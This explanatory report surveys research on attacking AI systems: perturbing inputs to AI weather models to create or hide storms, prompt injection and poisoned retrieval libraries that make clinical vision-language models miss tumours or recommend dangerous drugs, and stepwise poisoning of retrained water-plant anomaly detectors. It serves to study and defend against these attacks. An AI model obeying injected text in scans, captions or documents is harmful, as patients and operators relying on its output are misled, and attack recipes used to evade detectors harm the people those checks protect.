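That description is a grid covering the globe, with values for temperature, wind, pressure and humidity at several altitudes. No instrument measures all of these values. Satellites record radiation, from which meteorologists work out temperature and humidity, while weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys measure the air around them. *From space to forecast* (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to national weather services, receives about 800 million observations a day. After quality control, the centre makes about 60 million of them available to its main forecasting system, most from around 90 satellite instruments.

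Data assimilation merges these observations with a recent short-range forecast, the background. The result, the analysis, becomes the starting grid for the next forecast. For a single temperature, the calculation is

analysis = background + K × (observation − background), with K = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_o²),

where σ_b is the typical error of the background and σ_o that of the observation. Suppose the background is 20°C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a thermometer with a typical error of 2 degrees reads 22°C. Then K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, and the analysis is 20.4°C. An attacker who adds one degree to the reading moves the analysis by only 0.2 degrees.

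A real system solves this problem for millions of values together, so one observation also affects neighbouring points and related quantities. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, accounts for both when and where each observation was made.

### Forecasting in steps

GenCast, an AI model from Google, starts from two such grids, the current one and the one before it, and predicts the weather 12 hours later. It is a diffusion model, which means that it begins with random noise and removes the noise in about 20 rounds, guided by the two grids. What remains is the expected change in the weather, Z, and the forecast is

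X(t+1) = X(t) + S·Z(t+1),

where X is the grid and S converts the change into physical units. The model then treats its forecast as the current grid and repeats the process. A ten-day forecast takes 20 steps, and an error in the first grid can grow or fade at each of them, as in the error recursion described earlier. Different starting noise gives a different forecast, so forecasters can run GenCast many times to see how uncertain the outlook is.

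### A false storm in two days

*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) assumes an attacker who has complete knowledge of GenCast and can add a little noise to its starting grids. The paper limits this noise to 0.25% of the background error. Real observations are always noisy, so a change this small should not stand out.

For each of 100 populated places, the researchers searched for noise that would make GenCast forecast extreme weather there two days later. The search follows gradients, as PGD does for images. This takes a lot of computation with GenCast because a two-day forecast has four steps of about 20 rounds each, so the researchers approximated each step with a few representative rounds.

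Noise of about 0.08% of the background error was enough to push the forecast over the threshold for extreme wind or temperature, and less than 0.05% was enough for rain. At the full noise budget, the forecast wind speed rose by 30.7 metres per second (about 110 km/h), enough to turn a light breeze into a hurricane-force wind. Imgrund and colleagues estimate that such an attack would alter less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with a single weather satellite.

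They also attacked forecasts of real storms. One attack hid Cyclone Amphan, which struck India and Bangladesh in 2020, and another shifted the forecast track of Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Attempts to detect the altered inputs caught fewer than 3.1% of them.

### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models don't reproduce the butterfly effect, the sensitivity to tiny changes that made weather the textbook example of chaos. The chaos of real weather therefore doesn't explain why a tiny change to the observations can produce a storm in an AI forecast.

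In the atmosphere, errors spread from small weather systems to large ones, and they spread fastest at the smallest scales. Suppose an error takes two days to spread from systems 500 kilometres wide to systems 1,000 kilometres wide, one day from 250 to 500 kilometres, half a day from 125 to 250, and so on. However small the first error is, it reaches the 1,000-kilometre scale within 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 days. Each improvement in measurement therefore helps less than the last, because errors at smaller scales spread faster. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

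*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared error growth in physics-based and AI models. In ICON, a physics-based model, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. In the AI models, errors grew at a steady exponential rate regardless of their initial size, so each tenfold reduction in the starting grid's errors would add about the same amount of forecast time. Earlier research had found no butterfly effect in several AI models, including GenCast, the model that Imgrund and colleagues attacked.

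Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data. AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with a model whose grid points are about 31 kilometres apart. Most learn to predict 6 to 24 hours ahead in one step, and a thunderstorm can form and disappear within that time. The network therefore learns how small, fast processes affect large weather systems on average, but it doesn't simulate those processes, so errors in them cannot grow. By this account, the missing butterfly effect is a large part of why AI forecasts are so accurate.

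The researchers first tested the idea on Lorenz 96, a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained 12 identically designed networks on different selections of its data. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, forecast well and showed no butterfly effect. In networks trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, errors grew very fast, and forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

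Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, a well-known AI model that comes as four separate networks, with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. They ran each network on its own without retraining it. As the time step shrank, small errors began to grow faster, at a rate that depended on their size, and the forecasts became worse. Meteorologists often call a forecast skilful as long as its predicted departures from normal have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the real ones. The 24-hour network stayed above that level for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days.

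This test changes both the length of the time step and the number of steps. The 24-hour network needs about nine steps to cover 9.3 days, whereas the 1-hour network needs 48 steps to cover two days, so it has more chances to add its own errors. In Lorenz 96, however, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their slow error growth even at the shortest time step, which suggests that more steps alone do not create a butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the 1-hour network's behaviour only "butterfly-like", partly because the network produces more fine-scale variation than real weather data contain.

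### Random errors and chosen ones

Imgrund and colleagues could create a false storm in a forecast using very little noise, even though small errors appear to grow slowly in GenCast. This is probably because Hassanzadeh and colleagues measured error growth using random changes, while an attacker chooses the change that has the most effect.

For small changes, one can describe a forecast model by the factors g₁, g₂, …, gₙ by which it enlarges a change in each of n independent directions. A random change grows on average (as a root mean square) by

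√((g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²) / n),

but an attacker can put the whole change into the direction with the largest factor. Suppose there are a million directions, and the model enlarges one of them 1,000 times and leaves the size of the others unchanged. A random change then grows by a factor of about 1.4 and the chosen one by 1,000. A test with random errors would make this model look very stable.

Two details of the butterfly tests widen the gap. For ERA5-based models, the random changes were smooth patterns that repeated every 22 to 90 degrees around the globe, so they left out the finer patterns that an attacker could use. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also averaged the resulting differences in wind over most of the globe. The band they used for Pangu-Weather, from 60° south to 60° north, contains 43,200 one-degree squares. A false hurricane over one city that changed the wind by 30 metres per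 second in 25 of those squares would add about as much to the mean square difference as a change of 0.7 metres per second everywhere (ignoring the squares' different areas).

This reconciliation is an inference, since Hassanzadeh and colleagues did not test deliberately chosen changes. They do stress that a model without the butterfly effect is still chaotic and that its forecasts remain sensitive to the starting grid. Measuring both kinds of growth in the same copy of GenCast would test the inference directly.

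*Forecasting Fails* (Arif, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines another AI model, FourCastNet. It notes that when FourCastNet's developers added random noise to the starting grid, the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the original forecast. This is limited evidence of stability, because averaging cancels differences between individual forecasts. Arif and colleagues were able to steer the model by using gradients to choose the change. In their example, they made its 24-hour temperature forecast look more like the weather expected after 120 hours than like the actual weather after 24.

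The missing butterfly effect might even help an attacker, though no experiment described here tests this. In a model where every tiny error grows quickly, side effects of the tampering would soon interfere with the intended result. Slower error growth makes a model more predictable for both forecasters and attackers.

### Regional forecasts and cyclone tracks

The first FourCastNet attack did not limit the size of the change, and Arif and colleagues concede that a meteorologist could easily spot it. They therefore built a less noticeable version that alters only chosen quantities in a chosen region and penalizes abrupt or unrealistic values. Changing temperature alone still altered the forecast substantially, as did changing it only over South America. Without the smoothness penalty, the altered area was visible as a patch on the map. The evidence is mostly maps of individual cases, so it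 shows that regional attacks are possible but not how often they work.

Most people who act on a forecast want something more specific than a grid of values, such as a cyclone's path. Deng, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, attacked two programs that together predict these paths. Google DeepMind's GraphCast produces the forecast, and TempestExtremes searches it for cyclones using fixed criteria, such as low pressure, a warm core and strong wind. These criteria provide no gradient for the attack to use, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes. They computed a false forecast that would give the cyclone track they wanted, then searched for starting grids that would make GraphCast produce a similar forecast.

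They tested ten major cyclones over 38 six-hour steps, or nine and a half days. By their measure, the attack produced the desired track in 65% of cases, compared with 4% for a simpler gradient attack. They allowed each starting value to change by up to three standard deviations, so the changes were larger than the nearly invisible ones that Imgrund and colleagues studied. Some pressure-level heights fell slightly outside the range in the researchers' real cyclone data.

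Success depended on how far the attacker wanted to move the storm. For Hurricane Zeta (2020), the results were as follows:

| Attacker's goal | Share of the desired positions where the tracker found a cyclone | Counted as the desired track? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the original track | Not applicable | The track disappeared |
| Move it by 755 km on average | 0% | No |
| Move it by 480 km | 40% | No |
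| Move it by 240 km | 40% | Yes |
| Move it by 180 km | 50% | Yes |

The two successes in moving the storm are less impressive than they look, because Deng and colleagues counted a predicted position as correct if it lay within two degrees (about 222 kilometres) of the desired one. When the desired track was only 180 kilometres from the original on average, the original forecast might have passed this test without any attack. The 755-kilometre case is more informative, because the attack removed the real track but couldn't create the false one. Hiding a cyclone from the tracker may be easier than creating one because the attack only has to break one of the tracker's rules, whereas a false cyclone has to satisfy all of them at successive positions.

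Deng and colleagues offer two reasons for the failures at long distances: the required change may exceed the limit, and two starting grids may give too little control over a 38-step forecast.

In their tests, a detector trained only on normal weather data caught three of the ten altered inputs at its most sensitive setting. After the researchers adjusted it using examples of their attack on other cyclones, it caught eight of ten, with no false alarms on the ten clean inputs. At the strictest of the three settings, neither version caught any. The low detection rate that Imgrund and colleagues report may therefore not hold against a defender who has studied the attack, although their smaller changes would be harder to find.

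### What stands between the attacker and a public warning

The assumption that the attacker knows the model is fairly realistic because, as Deng and colleagues note, the code and trained weights of most widely used AI weather models are public. An attacker would still need to know which version a service runs, or rely on an attack designed on one model also working on another.

Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, provide some evidence on whether these attacks transfer between models. They sought ways to reduce real rainfall and used the method of Imgrund and colleagues for comparison. On 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022, that method removed 95% of the rain that GenCast forecast in the target area 12 hours after the change, using only about 14 seconds of computing per event. This confirms that GenCast is easy to steer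 over a single step. When the researchers gave the altered grids to GraphCast, the forecast rain also decreased in examples from India and Brazil, but not enough in one from Japan.

Access to the starting grid is a much stronger assumption. Imgrund, Arif, Deng and their colleagues all changed grid values directly, whereas a real attacker would have to change observations and let data assimilation turn them into a grid. By ECMWF's figures, 0.1% of the observations it uses would be about 60,000 a day. One average satellite instrument might supply about ten times as many, so someone who controls a satellite's data could alter that number. But a satellite measures only certain quantities along its path, and assimilation blends its data with other data. The attacker would have to find false readings that produce the intended changes to the grid after this blending. The comparison with a single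 satellite therefore estimates only the attack's size, and the experiments did not show that controlling one satellite is enough.

Quality control gives limited protection. It can reject a reading of 60°C in London, but it would probably accept changes well below an instrument's usual noise. It mainly forces the attacker to keep each change small.

New observations also help undo the damage. The altered analysis produces an altered short-range forecast, which becomes the background for the next analysis, so some of the false information survives. In the earlier example with K = 0.2, each round of unaltered observations removes 20% of the remaining error at that point. To keep a false storm in successive forecasts, an attacker would probably have to tamper with observations repeatedly and adjust the changes each time.

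A second forecast is a useful check if it responds differently to the same false data. ECMWF runs both a physics-based system and an AI system, AIFS, but both depend on the same observations. The physics-based model may still correct some tampering, since Ueyama and colleagues note that changes that upset the physical balance between quantities such as wind and pressure may quickly die out in such models. They did not test this, and doing so would require careful preparation of the starting data.

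They did find that the attack produced implausible weather in GenCast. Its largest changes to wind and temperature were high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly at low and middle levels. In some cases the forecast rain disappeared with no increase nearby, whereas their own gentler method moved part of it to neighbouring areas. A forecaster who looks at the whole map might notice this.

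Human forecasters would also question a hurricane that appears in only one forecast, and satellite pictures would show them a cyclone missing from the model's forecast. They would have more trouble spotting a modest change, such as a landfall 150 kilometres further along the coast, because unaltered forecasts often differ by that much. Such a change could still lead officials to evacuate the wrong district. For a service with several models and experienced staff, it is probably more dangerous than an attack that adds or removes a whole storm.

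*Explainability and Adversarial Vulnerability in AI-Based Weather Forecasting Systems* (Mahendran, Schmidt and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), a white paper prepared for ECMWF, reports that nobody has observed such attacks on operational systems and that they would take substantial expertise and sustained effort. But it identifies plausible motives, since forecasts affect agriculture, energy and commodity prices. It recommends strict access control, training on adversarial examples, monitoring for anomalies and hiring testers to attack the system.

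People have interfered with weather data in simpler ways. Hackers broke into the US weather agency NOAA in 2014 and temporarily disrupted its satellite imagery. Deng and colleagues report that French authorities more recently investigated suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport, after unusual spikes coincided with profitable bets on the weather. Neither case involved an attack on an AI model, and someone who can profit directly from a false reading doesn't need to manipulate a forecast.

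### How far services rely on AI

The consequences of a successful attack depend on how much forecasters rely on the AI model. ECMWF now runs AIFS operationally alongside its physics-based system. Its *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes a new experimental model for longer forecasts, up to six weeks ahead. Hassanzadeh and colleagues write that other leading centres are also bringing AI models into operation.

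Forecasting directly from observations, without first merging them into an analysis, would also affect the attack itself. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes AI-DOP, a prototype that does this every day. It uses the latest 30 hours of observations and can produce a forecast within minutes of the newest ones arriving. It could serve as a check on the other systems, though only a partly independent one because it takes its data from the same collection.

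AI-DOP could also make an attacker's calculation easier. The attacker could in principle compute gradients from the forecast back to the observations that the model reads, without having to work out how a separate assimilation system would blend in the false readings. ECMWF lists real-time quality control of observations among the challenges that the prototype still faces.

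## Hidden text and false documents in clinical AI

Clinical assistants built on language models accept scans, letters, laboratory reports and typed questions, all of which can contain sentences. An attacker who gets a sentence into a patient's file may be able to give the model instructions long after its training has ended. This isn't possible with the starting grid of a weather forecast, which contains only numbers, so an attacker can change the data but can't instruct the model.

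### How content becomes an instruction

A vision-language model processes text and images together. Software cuts an image into patches and turns each patch, like each word, into a list of numbers. The model then predicts an answer from one long sequence containing the developer's standing instructions, the doctor's question, the image and any attached documents. Developers mark the parts of this sequence and train the model to give their own instructions priority, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

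Prompt injection exploits this weakness. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as supplying input that the model interprets as instructions rather than data. In direct injection, the user types the instruction. In indirect injection, it arrives in outside material, such as a website or a clinical note imported from another hospital. Vision-language models can read words in pictures, so a scan can also carry an instruction. The attacker doesn't need gradients or access to the model, only a way to alter something it will read.

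### Missed tumours

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested the attack on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. There were three images of each of six types: CT, MRI and ultrasound scans of the liver, photographs of melanomas, endoscopy pictures and stained tissue samples. The researchers asked four models from 2024 to describe the images, with and without an added instruction to overlook the disease. Over 594 attacks, the share of missed lesions rose in every model:

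| Model | Lesions missed without an attack | Lesions missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were in large, clear letters, while others were tiny or dark grey on black, the usual background of a radiology image. Hiding the text made little difference with GPT-4o and Reka Core. Low contrast weakened the attack on the two Claude models, cutting the rate of missed lesions from 69% to 14% for Claude 3 Opus and from 58% to 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 14% is lower than Claude 3 Opus's rate without any attack, so that model probably couldn't read the faint text. The difference between those two rates may be chance in a small sample.

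Every image showed a cancer, so the study measured missed disease but not false alarms. Even without an attack, the models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions, although the researchers had chosen conspicuous ones. That error rate was too high for a hospital to rely on the models alone.

### False captions in surgical video

In February 2026, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues extended the work to video in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They showed four models 100 clips of operations and colonoscopies, most 30 seconds long, and asked questions such as whether the patient was bleeding or whether a needle was still inside the body. The visual attack added a caption that looked like a detection system's display and gave a wrong answer. Because such a caption contains no commands, a filter that looks only for commands would miss it.

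| Frames with the caption | Accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Accuracy of o4-mini-high |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 65% |
| First frame only | 71% | 44% |
| First half | 54% | 30% |
| All | 50% | 24% |

A 30-second clip at 25 frames per second has 750 frames, so the caption in the first frame altered about 0.13% of the video. It still lowered o4-mini-high's score by 21 percentage points. If the model examines only a sample of the frames, as many video models do, the captioned frame makes up much more than 0.13% of its input.

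False captions could also make a model report bleeding that wasn't there. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption reporting blood reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 3%. On clips that did show bleeding, text disguised as a routine equipment reading lowered the accuracy of o4-mini-high from 80% to 50%, the same drop as with the obvious caption. The disguised text affected Gemini 2.5 Pro less, lowering its accuracy only from 100% to 93%. A surgical team watching the screen could easily mistake the disguised text for part of the normal display.

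Zhang and colleagues explain that these models learn correlations between text and pictures but have no principled way to resolve conflicts between them, and often follow the text. They also asked the models to describe the colour, flow, source and amount of any blood before answering. Under attack, these descriptions became wrong too, so the researchers conclude that the captions disrupt perception as well as the final decision. This is plausible but not certain, because a model's written steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. Writing out the steps raised Qwen 2.5-VL's score under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

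### Altered prompts and newer models

An attacker can also change the standing instructions themselves, for example as the supplier of a customised chatbot whose users can't see them. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tried this with about 200 summaries of real hospital notes. The table shows how often the models made each recommendation:

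| Recommendation | GPT-4, normal | GPT-4, altered | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 100% | 4% | 88% | 6% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 81% | 1% | 61% |
| MRI scan | 25% | 89% | 30% | 94% |

Here the models followed instructions from the party entitled to give them, so the result shows how much harm a dishonest supplier can do, not that the models confused data with instructions. GPT-4o was no more robust than the older GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the older Llama 2. The vaccine attack worked less well on published case reports. These often describe how the patient fared after treatment, and when they did, GPT-4 was less likely to infer that a vaccine would cause complications.

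The same team produced similar changes by fine-tuning models on harmful answers. The effect grew with the share of poisoned examples, as expected when the poison has no secret trigger. For CT scans and X-rays, it levelled off only when about 75% of the examples were poisoned.

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated conversations between patients and chatbots. Injected text led three inexpensive models to give unsafe advice in 102 of 108 conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without it. In October 2025, the researchers tried their most dangerous scenario on three leading models. The attack succeeded if the model recommended thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. It succeeded in five of five attempts with GPT-5, five of five with Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five with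 Claude 4.5 Sonnet. None of the models recommended the drug without an attack. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate success rates precisely, since an attack that works 55% of the time would succeed in all five about one time in 20, but they are enough to show that these models were not close to immune.

In that test, malicious code in the patient's browser changed the question before it reached the model. Such code could probably change the displayed answer too, so even a perfectly robust model wouldn't protect the patient. Robustness matters more when the attack is hidden in a scan or document, because the attacker doesn't control the reader's computer.

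The newest models in these clinical tests date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. The tests also mostly used models without the filters that a hospital product might add. The results are poor estimates of today's attack success rates, but earlier generations of models did not improve, so newer ones may not have solved the problem.

### False entries in a medical library

Many clinical systems look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. An encoder, a network that summarises content as a list of numbers, processes every item in the library in advance. When a question arrives, the encoder turns it into a list q and compares it with each stored list d, usually by cosine similarity:

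similarity = (q·d) / (|q| |d|).

The system adds the best matches to the prompt, and the model bases its answer on them.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attacked systems that draw on libraries of chest X-rays and tissue images. These systems compare a new patient's image with the stored ones and pass on the closest match's text. Chest X-rays look much alike, so the lists of numbers that represent them form tight groups. The researchers used PGD to change a stored image by at most 16 brightness steps per pixel, which moved its numbers to the centre of a group. The altered image is then a close match for many future patients, and the attacker doesn't need to know their questions.

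They also rewrote the accompanying reports. A model often uses its medical knowledge to correct a blatant error, so they kept the false reports within the range of reasonable disagreement, for example by understating severity or naming a similar-looking disease.

The attack worked with only forty false entries, less than 1% of each library. In one chest X-ray library, a false entry was the best match for 33% of queries and among the top five for 76%. The share of false documents is a misleading measure of this attack because the model never reads the whole library. In the main tests, it read only the best match, so when that entry was false, all of its retrieved evidence was false.

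Across five models, the attack lowered performance by an average of 8.78%. GPT-5's results on yes-or-no questions about one X-ray collection give more detail than this average. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, GPT-5 scored 61 without a library and 73 with a clean one. With a poisoned library it scored 63 or 67, depending on the encoder, so even poisoned retrieval was slightly better than none. But on the questions for which the system had retrieved a false entry, GPT-5 scored 50. Yang, Zheng and colleagues don't give its score on those questions with a clean library, and some of them may have been harder to begin with.

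To find out whether people could spot the false reports, the team asked two medical PhD candidates to pick them out of 200 texts. It scored them by F1:

F1 = 2 × false texts found / (texts flagged + false texts present).

A perfect reader would score 1. The two readers averaged 0.486 when there were 20 false texts and 0.087 when there were only two. A reader who flagged 21 texts and caught one of the two false ones would also score 0.087.

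Most of that drop could have occurred because there were fewer false texts to find, just as the knowledge-graph filter would lose precision if harmful answers were rare. A reader who finds half of the false texts and wrongly flags 10% of the genuine ones would score 0.42 with 20 false texts and 0.09 with two. The test therefore doesn't show that the rarer texts were better disguised. A doctor with the patient's own scan would have more evidence than the two readers, who judged texts.

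### Filters and cross-checks

Goh and colleagues recommend four layers of protection: controlling who can use the system, screening inputs, limiting what the model's output can do, and requiring a person to approve important actions. For instance, a model could draft a change to a patient's medication but not enter it. They offer this as a framework and don't measure its effect.

One of the strongest results for an individual defence comes from *TRIS* (2026), which screens retrieved passages in three stages, partly by looking for the structure that a planted passage needs to be both retrieved and persuasive. It has been effective on general-knowledge questions, but the false medical reports may be harder to catch because they lack an obvious structure of this kind.

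| Defence | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Reminding the model of its ethical duties (Clusmann and colleagues) | Attack success fell from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet; no success with the other three models |
| Having a second copy of the model supervise the first (Clusmann and colleagues) | No success with Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core |
| Rewording the input (Yang, Jin and colleagues) | Attack success fell by 33 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama 3.3 |
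| Seven simple filters, tested separately (Yang, Zheng and colleagues) | A false entry still reached the top five for 58% to 76% of queries, compared with 76% unfiltered |
| Three-stage screening (*TRIS*) | Attack success fell from 67%, 87% and 64% on three sets of questions to 3%, 14% and 4% |

When the attacker reworded the passages to evade the *TRIS* defence, turning on the defence's last stage cut the attack's success rate from 32% to 15%. This stage adds 16 to 19 seconds to every question, which may be acceptable for a written report but not during an operation.

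Comparing two components is another option, provided that they don't fail together. *Coupled or Independent?* (Paul, Shovo and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that classifies photographs of skin as cancer or not. One component retrieves similar past cases and takes a majority vote. A vision-language model then gives its own answer based on the photograph and those cases. The researchers put faint, misleading diagnostic text on each photograph and tested whether disagreement between the two components could signal an attack.

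The result depended on whether the system cropped the photograph to the skin lesion before or after searching. When it cropped first, the text stayed large enough for the retrieval component to read, and both components were wrong in 55% of cases. When it searched with the whole photograph, shrinking the image made the text almost illegible to that component, and both were wrong in 35%. With only two possible answers, two wrong components always agree, so the alarm caught 29% of faulty cases when the system cropped first and 57% when it searched first.

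These figures imply that at least one component failed in about 77% and 81% of cases respectively. The order hardly changed how often something went wrong, but it halved the chance that the alarm would detect it. Both language models in the test were small, so the percentages may not apply to leading systems.

### Whether the clinician catches the error

Hospitals generally expect a doctor to check the model's answer, but in controlled tests doctors often fail to. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 test cases, far more often than a product in use would be, and no patient's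 care depended on the answers.

Hidden text that suppresses a finding causes a different error, because the doctor sees no warning. Sánchez describes a relevant eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. The readers' median detection rate for cancers that the AI had missed was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The lack of a warning apparently reassured them, although the sample was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

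*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites another simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved unaided. Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reports, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received erroneous suggestions still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped at all.

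Researchers can't ethically give false advice to doctors who are treating patients, so the evidence from real care concerns accidental errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of automated heart readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. The acceptance rate was lower than in the mammogram experiment.

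Individual doctors may also be unable to tell that a system is failing. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis warning model before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, the evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Each clinician had seen only a few alerts at a time. An attack that affected one patient in a hundred would be even harder for a clinician to notice.

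*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, reports a more reassuring result. Its researchers did little better than chance when they tried to tell from physicians' notes whether the chatbot had assisted a consultation, which suggests that the physicians didn't copy its assessments. But the trial didn't test how physicians would respond to deliberately false advice, and a physician who merely agrees with a chatbot may leave no trace of it in the notes.

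Doctors could protect their judgement by reading the scan before they see the AI's answer, but that would take time that hospitals hope to save by using AI. In a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the reading workload by 44%, partly by replacing standard double reading. A hospital that kept a fully independent human reading as a defence against tampering would give up some of that saving.

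## A water plant's alarm that is retrained on its own sensor data

If operators keep retraining a model on the data it monitors, false data can change the model, and the danger can remain after the data is removed. A false document can mislead a clinical assistant only until somebody removes it, because the document doesn't change the model.

This is a risk for industrial control systems, the networked computers that run water plants, power stations and factories. In a water plant, a sensor measures the water level in a tank and sends it to a small computer called the controller, which opens valves and starts pumps. If an attacker makes the sensor report that the tank is nearly empty, the controller can keep filling the tank until it overflows. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025) warns that attackers increasingly target such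 systems.

### Learning what is normal

Plants have long recordings of normal operation but few of attacks, so engineers often train attack detectors on normal data alone. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and reconstructs the input from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the network must rely on regularities, such as the water level rising when the inlet valve is open. It therefore reconstructs familiar readings well and unfamiliar ones badly.

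If yⱼ(t) is the reading of sensor j at time t and ŷⱼ(t) is its reconstruction, the reconstruction error is the largest gap across all sensors:

r(t) = maxⱼ |ŷⱼ(t) − yⱼ(t)|.

The alarm goes off when r(t) stays above a threshold τ for a window of consecutive readings, so a brief spike doesn't trigger it. Engineers usually rescale the readings first. If each sensor's normal range is rescaled to a width of 1, a threshold of 0.2 allows errors of up to a fifth of that range.

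A water plant's normal behavior changes as pumps wear and demand shifts, which researchers call concept drift. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites an experiment with two sets of recordings made at different times in the same test plant. The plant had changed so much that a detector trained on the older set was useless until the researchers retrained it. *Data-driven mitigation of catastrophic forgetting in dynamic physical layer attack detection* (2026) lists several ways to keep a detector up to date, such as retraining it from scratch on each new batch of data or adjusting its existing weights. Both methods use new data from the sensors that the detector is supposed to check.

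A sensible operator excludes from retraining any data that set off the alarm, so an attacker has to supply false readings that don't trigger the current detector.

### Fifty small steps

Suppose a simpler alarm goes off when a tank's reported level is more than 50 mm above its recent mean, which is now 500 mm. An attacker who controls the level sensor wants it to report 800 mm, so that the controller drains the tank until a pump runs dry. The alarm would catch that reading today, so the attacker reports a level just under 550 mm all day instead. At night the software updates the mean, giving the day's readings a weight of one tenth:

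0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 550 = 505.

The alarm level is now 555 mm, and the next day the attacker reports a level just under that. Each round of retraining adds 5 mm, so after about 50 rounds the alarm level reaches 800 mm and the dangerous reading passes as normal.

In general, the number of rounds is

(D − m) / (w·m),

where D is the distance from the original mean to the reading the attacker wants, m is the margin and w is the weight of the new data. Halving the margin to 25 mm raises the number from 50 to 110, because every step is smaller and the attacker has further to go.

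Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed alarms of this type, which measure how far new data lie from the mean of past data. When the software uses a fixed amount of recent data, the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs grows in proportion to how far they want to move the mean. When it keeps all past data, each new reading counts for less and less, and the amount needed grows exponentially. If the software in the example started with ten days of data and never discarded any, the attacker would need about 1,550 days. However, the alarm would also adapt very slowly to real changes in the plant.

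### Seven attacks on a test plant

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai showed that an attacker could lead an autoencoder in the same way. They used recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant at a university in Singapore. The data contain 51 signals, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks. The researchers chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level. They assumed the attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. The recordings didn't include the true levels during the attacks, so the researchers recreated each attack by altering normal data.

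Their simpler method works much like the tank example. It generates false readings halfway between the current signal and the planned attack. If these would set off the alarm, it tries a smaller step. Otherwise it adds them to the training data, retrains the detector and continues from there. A second method uses gradients to calculate how changing the false readings would alter the retrained detector's weights.

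The table shows how many of the seven attacks each method could hide. The sequence length is the number of consecutive time points that the detector examines together.

| Sequence length | Hidden by the stepwise method | Poisoned samples it needed | Hidden by the gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 1 to 11 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 to 31 | 5 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 to 35 | 5 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 to 39 | 4 |

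The attack is slower than these numbers make it look. Each poisoned sample is a stretch of readings long enough to cover a full cycle of the signal, such as a tank filling and emptying. In tests with artificial signals, the poisoned data was often several times larger than the original training set.

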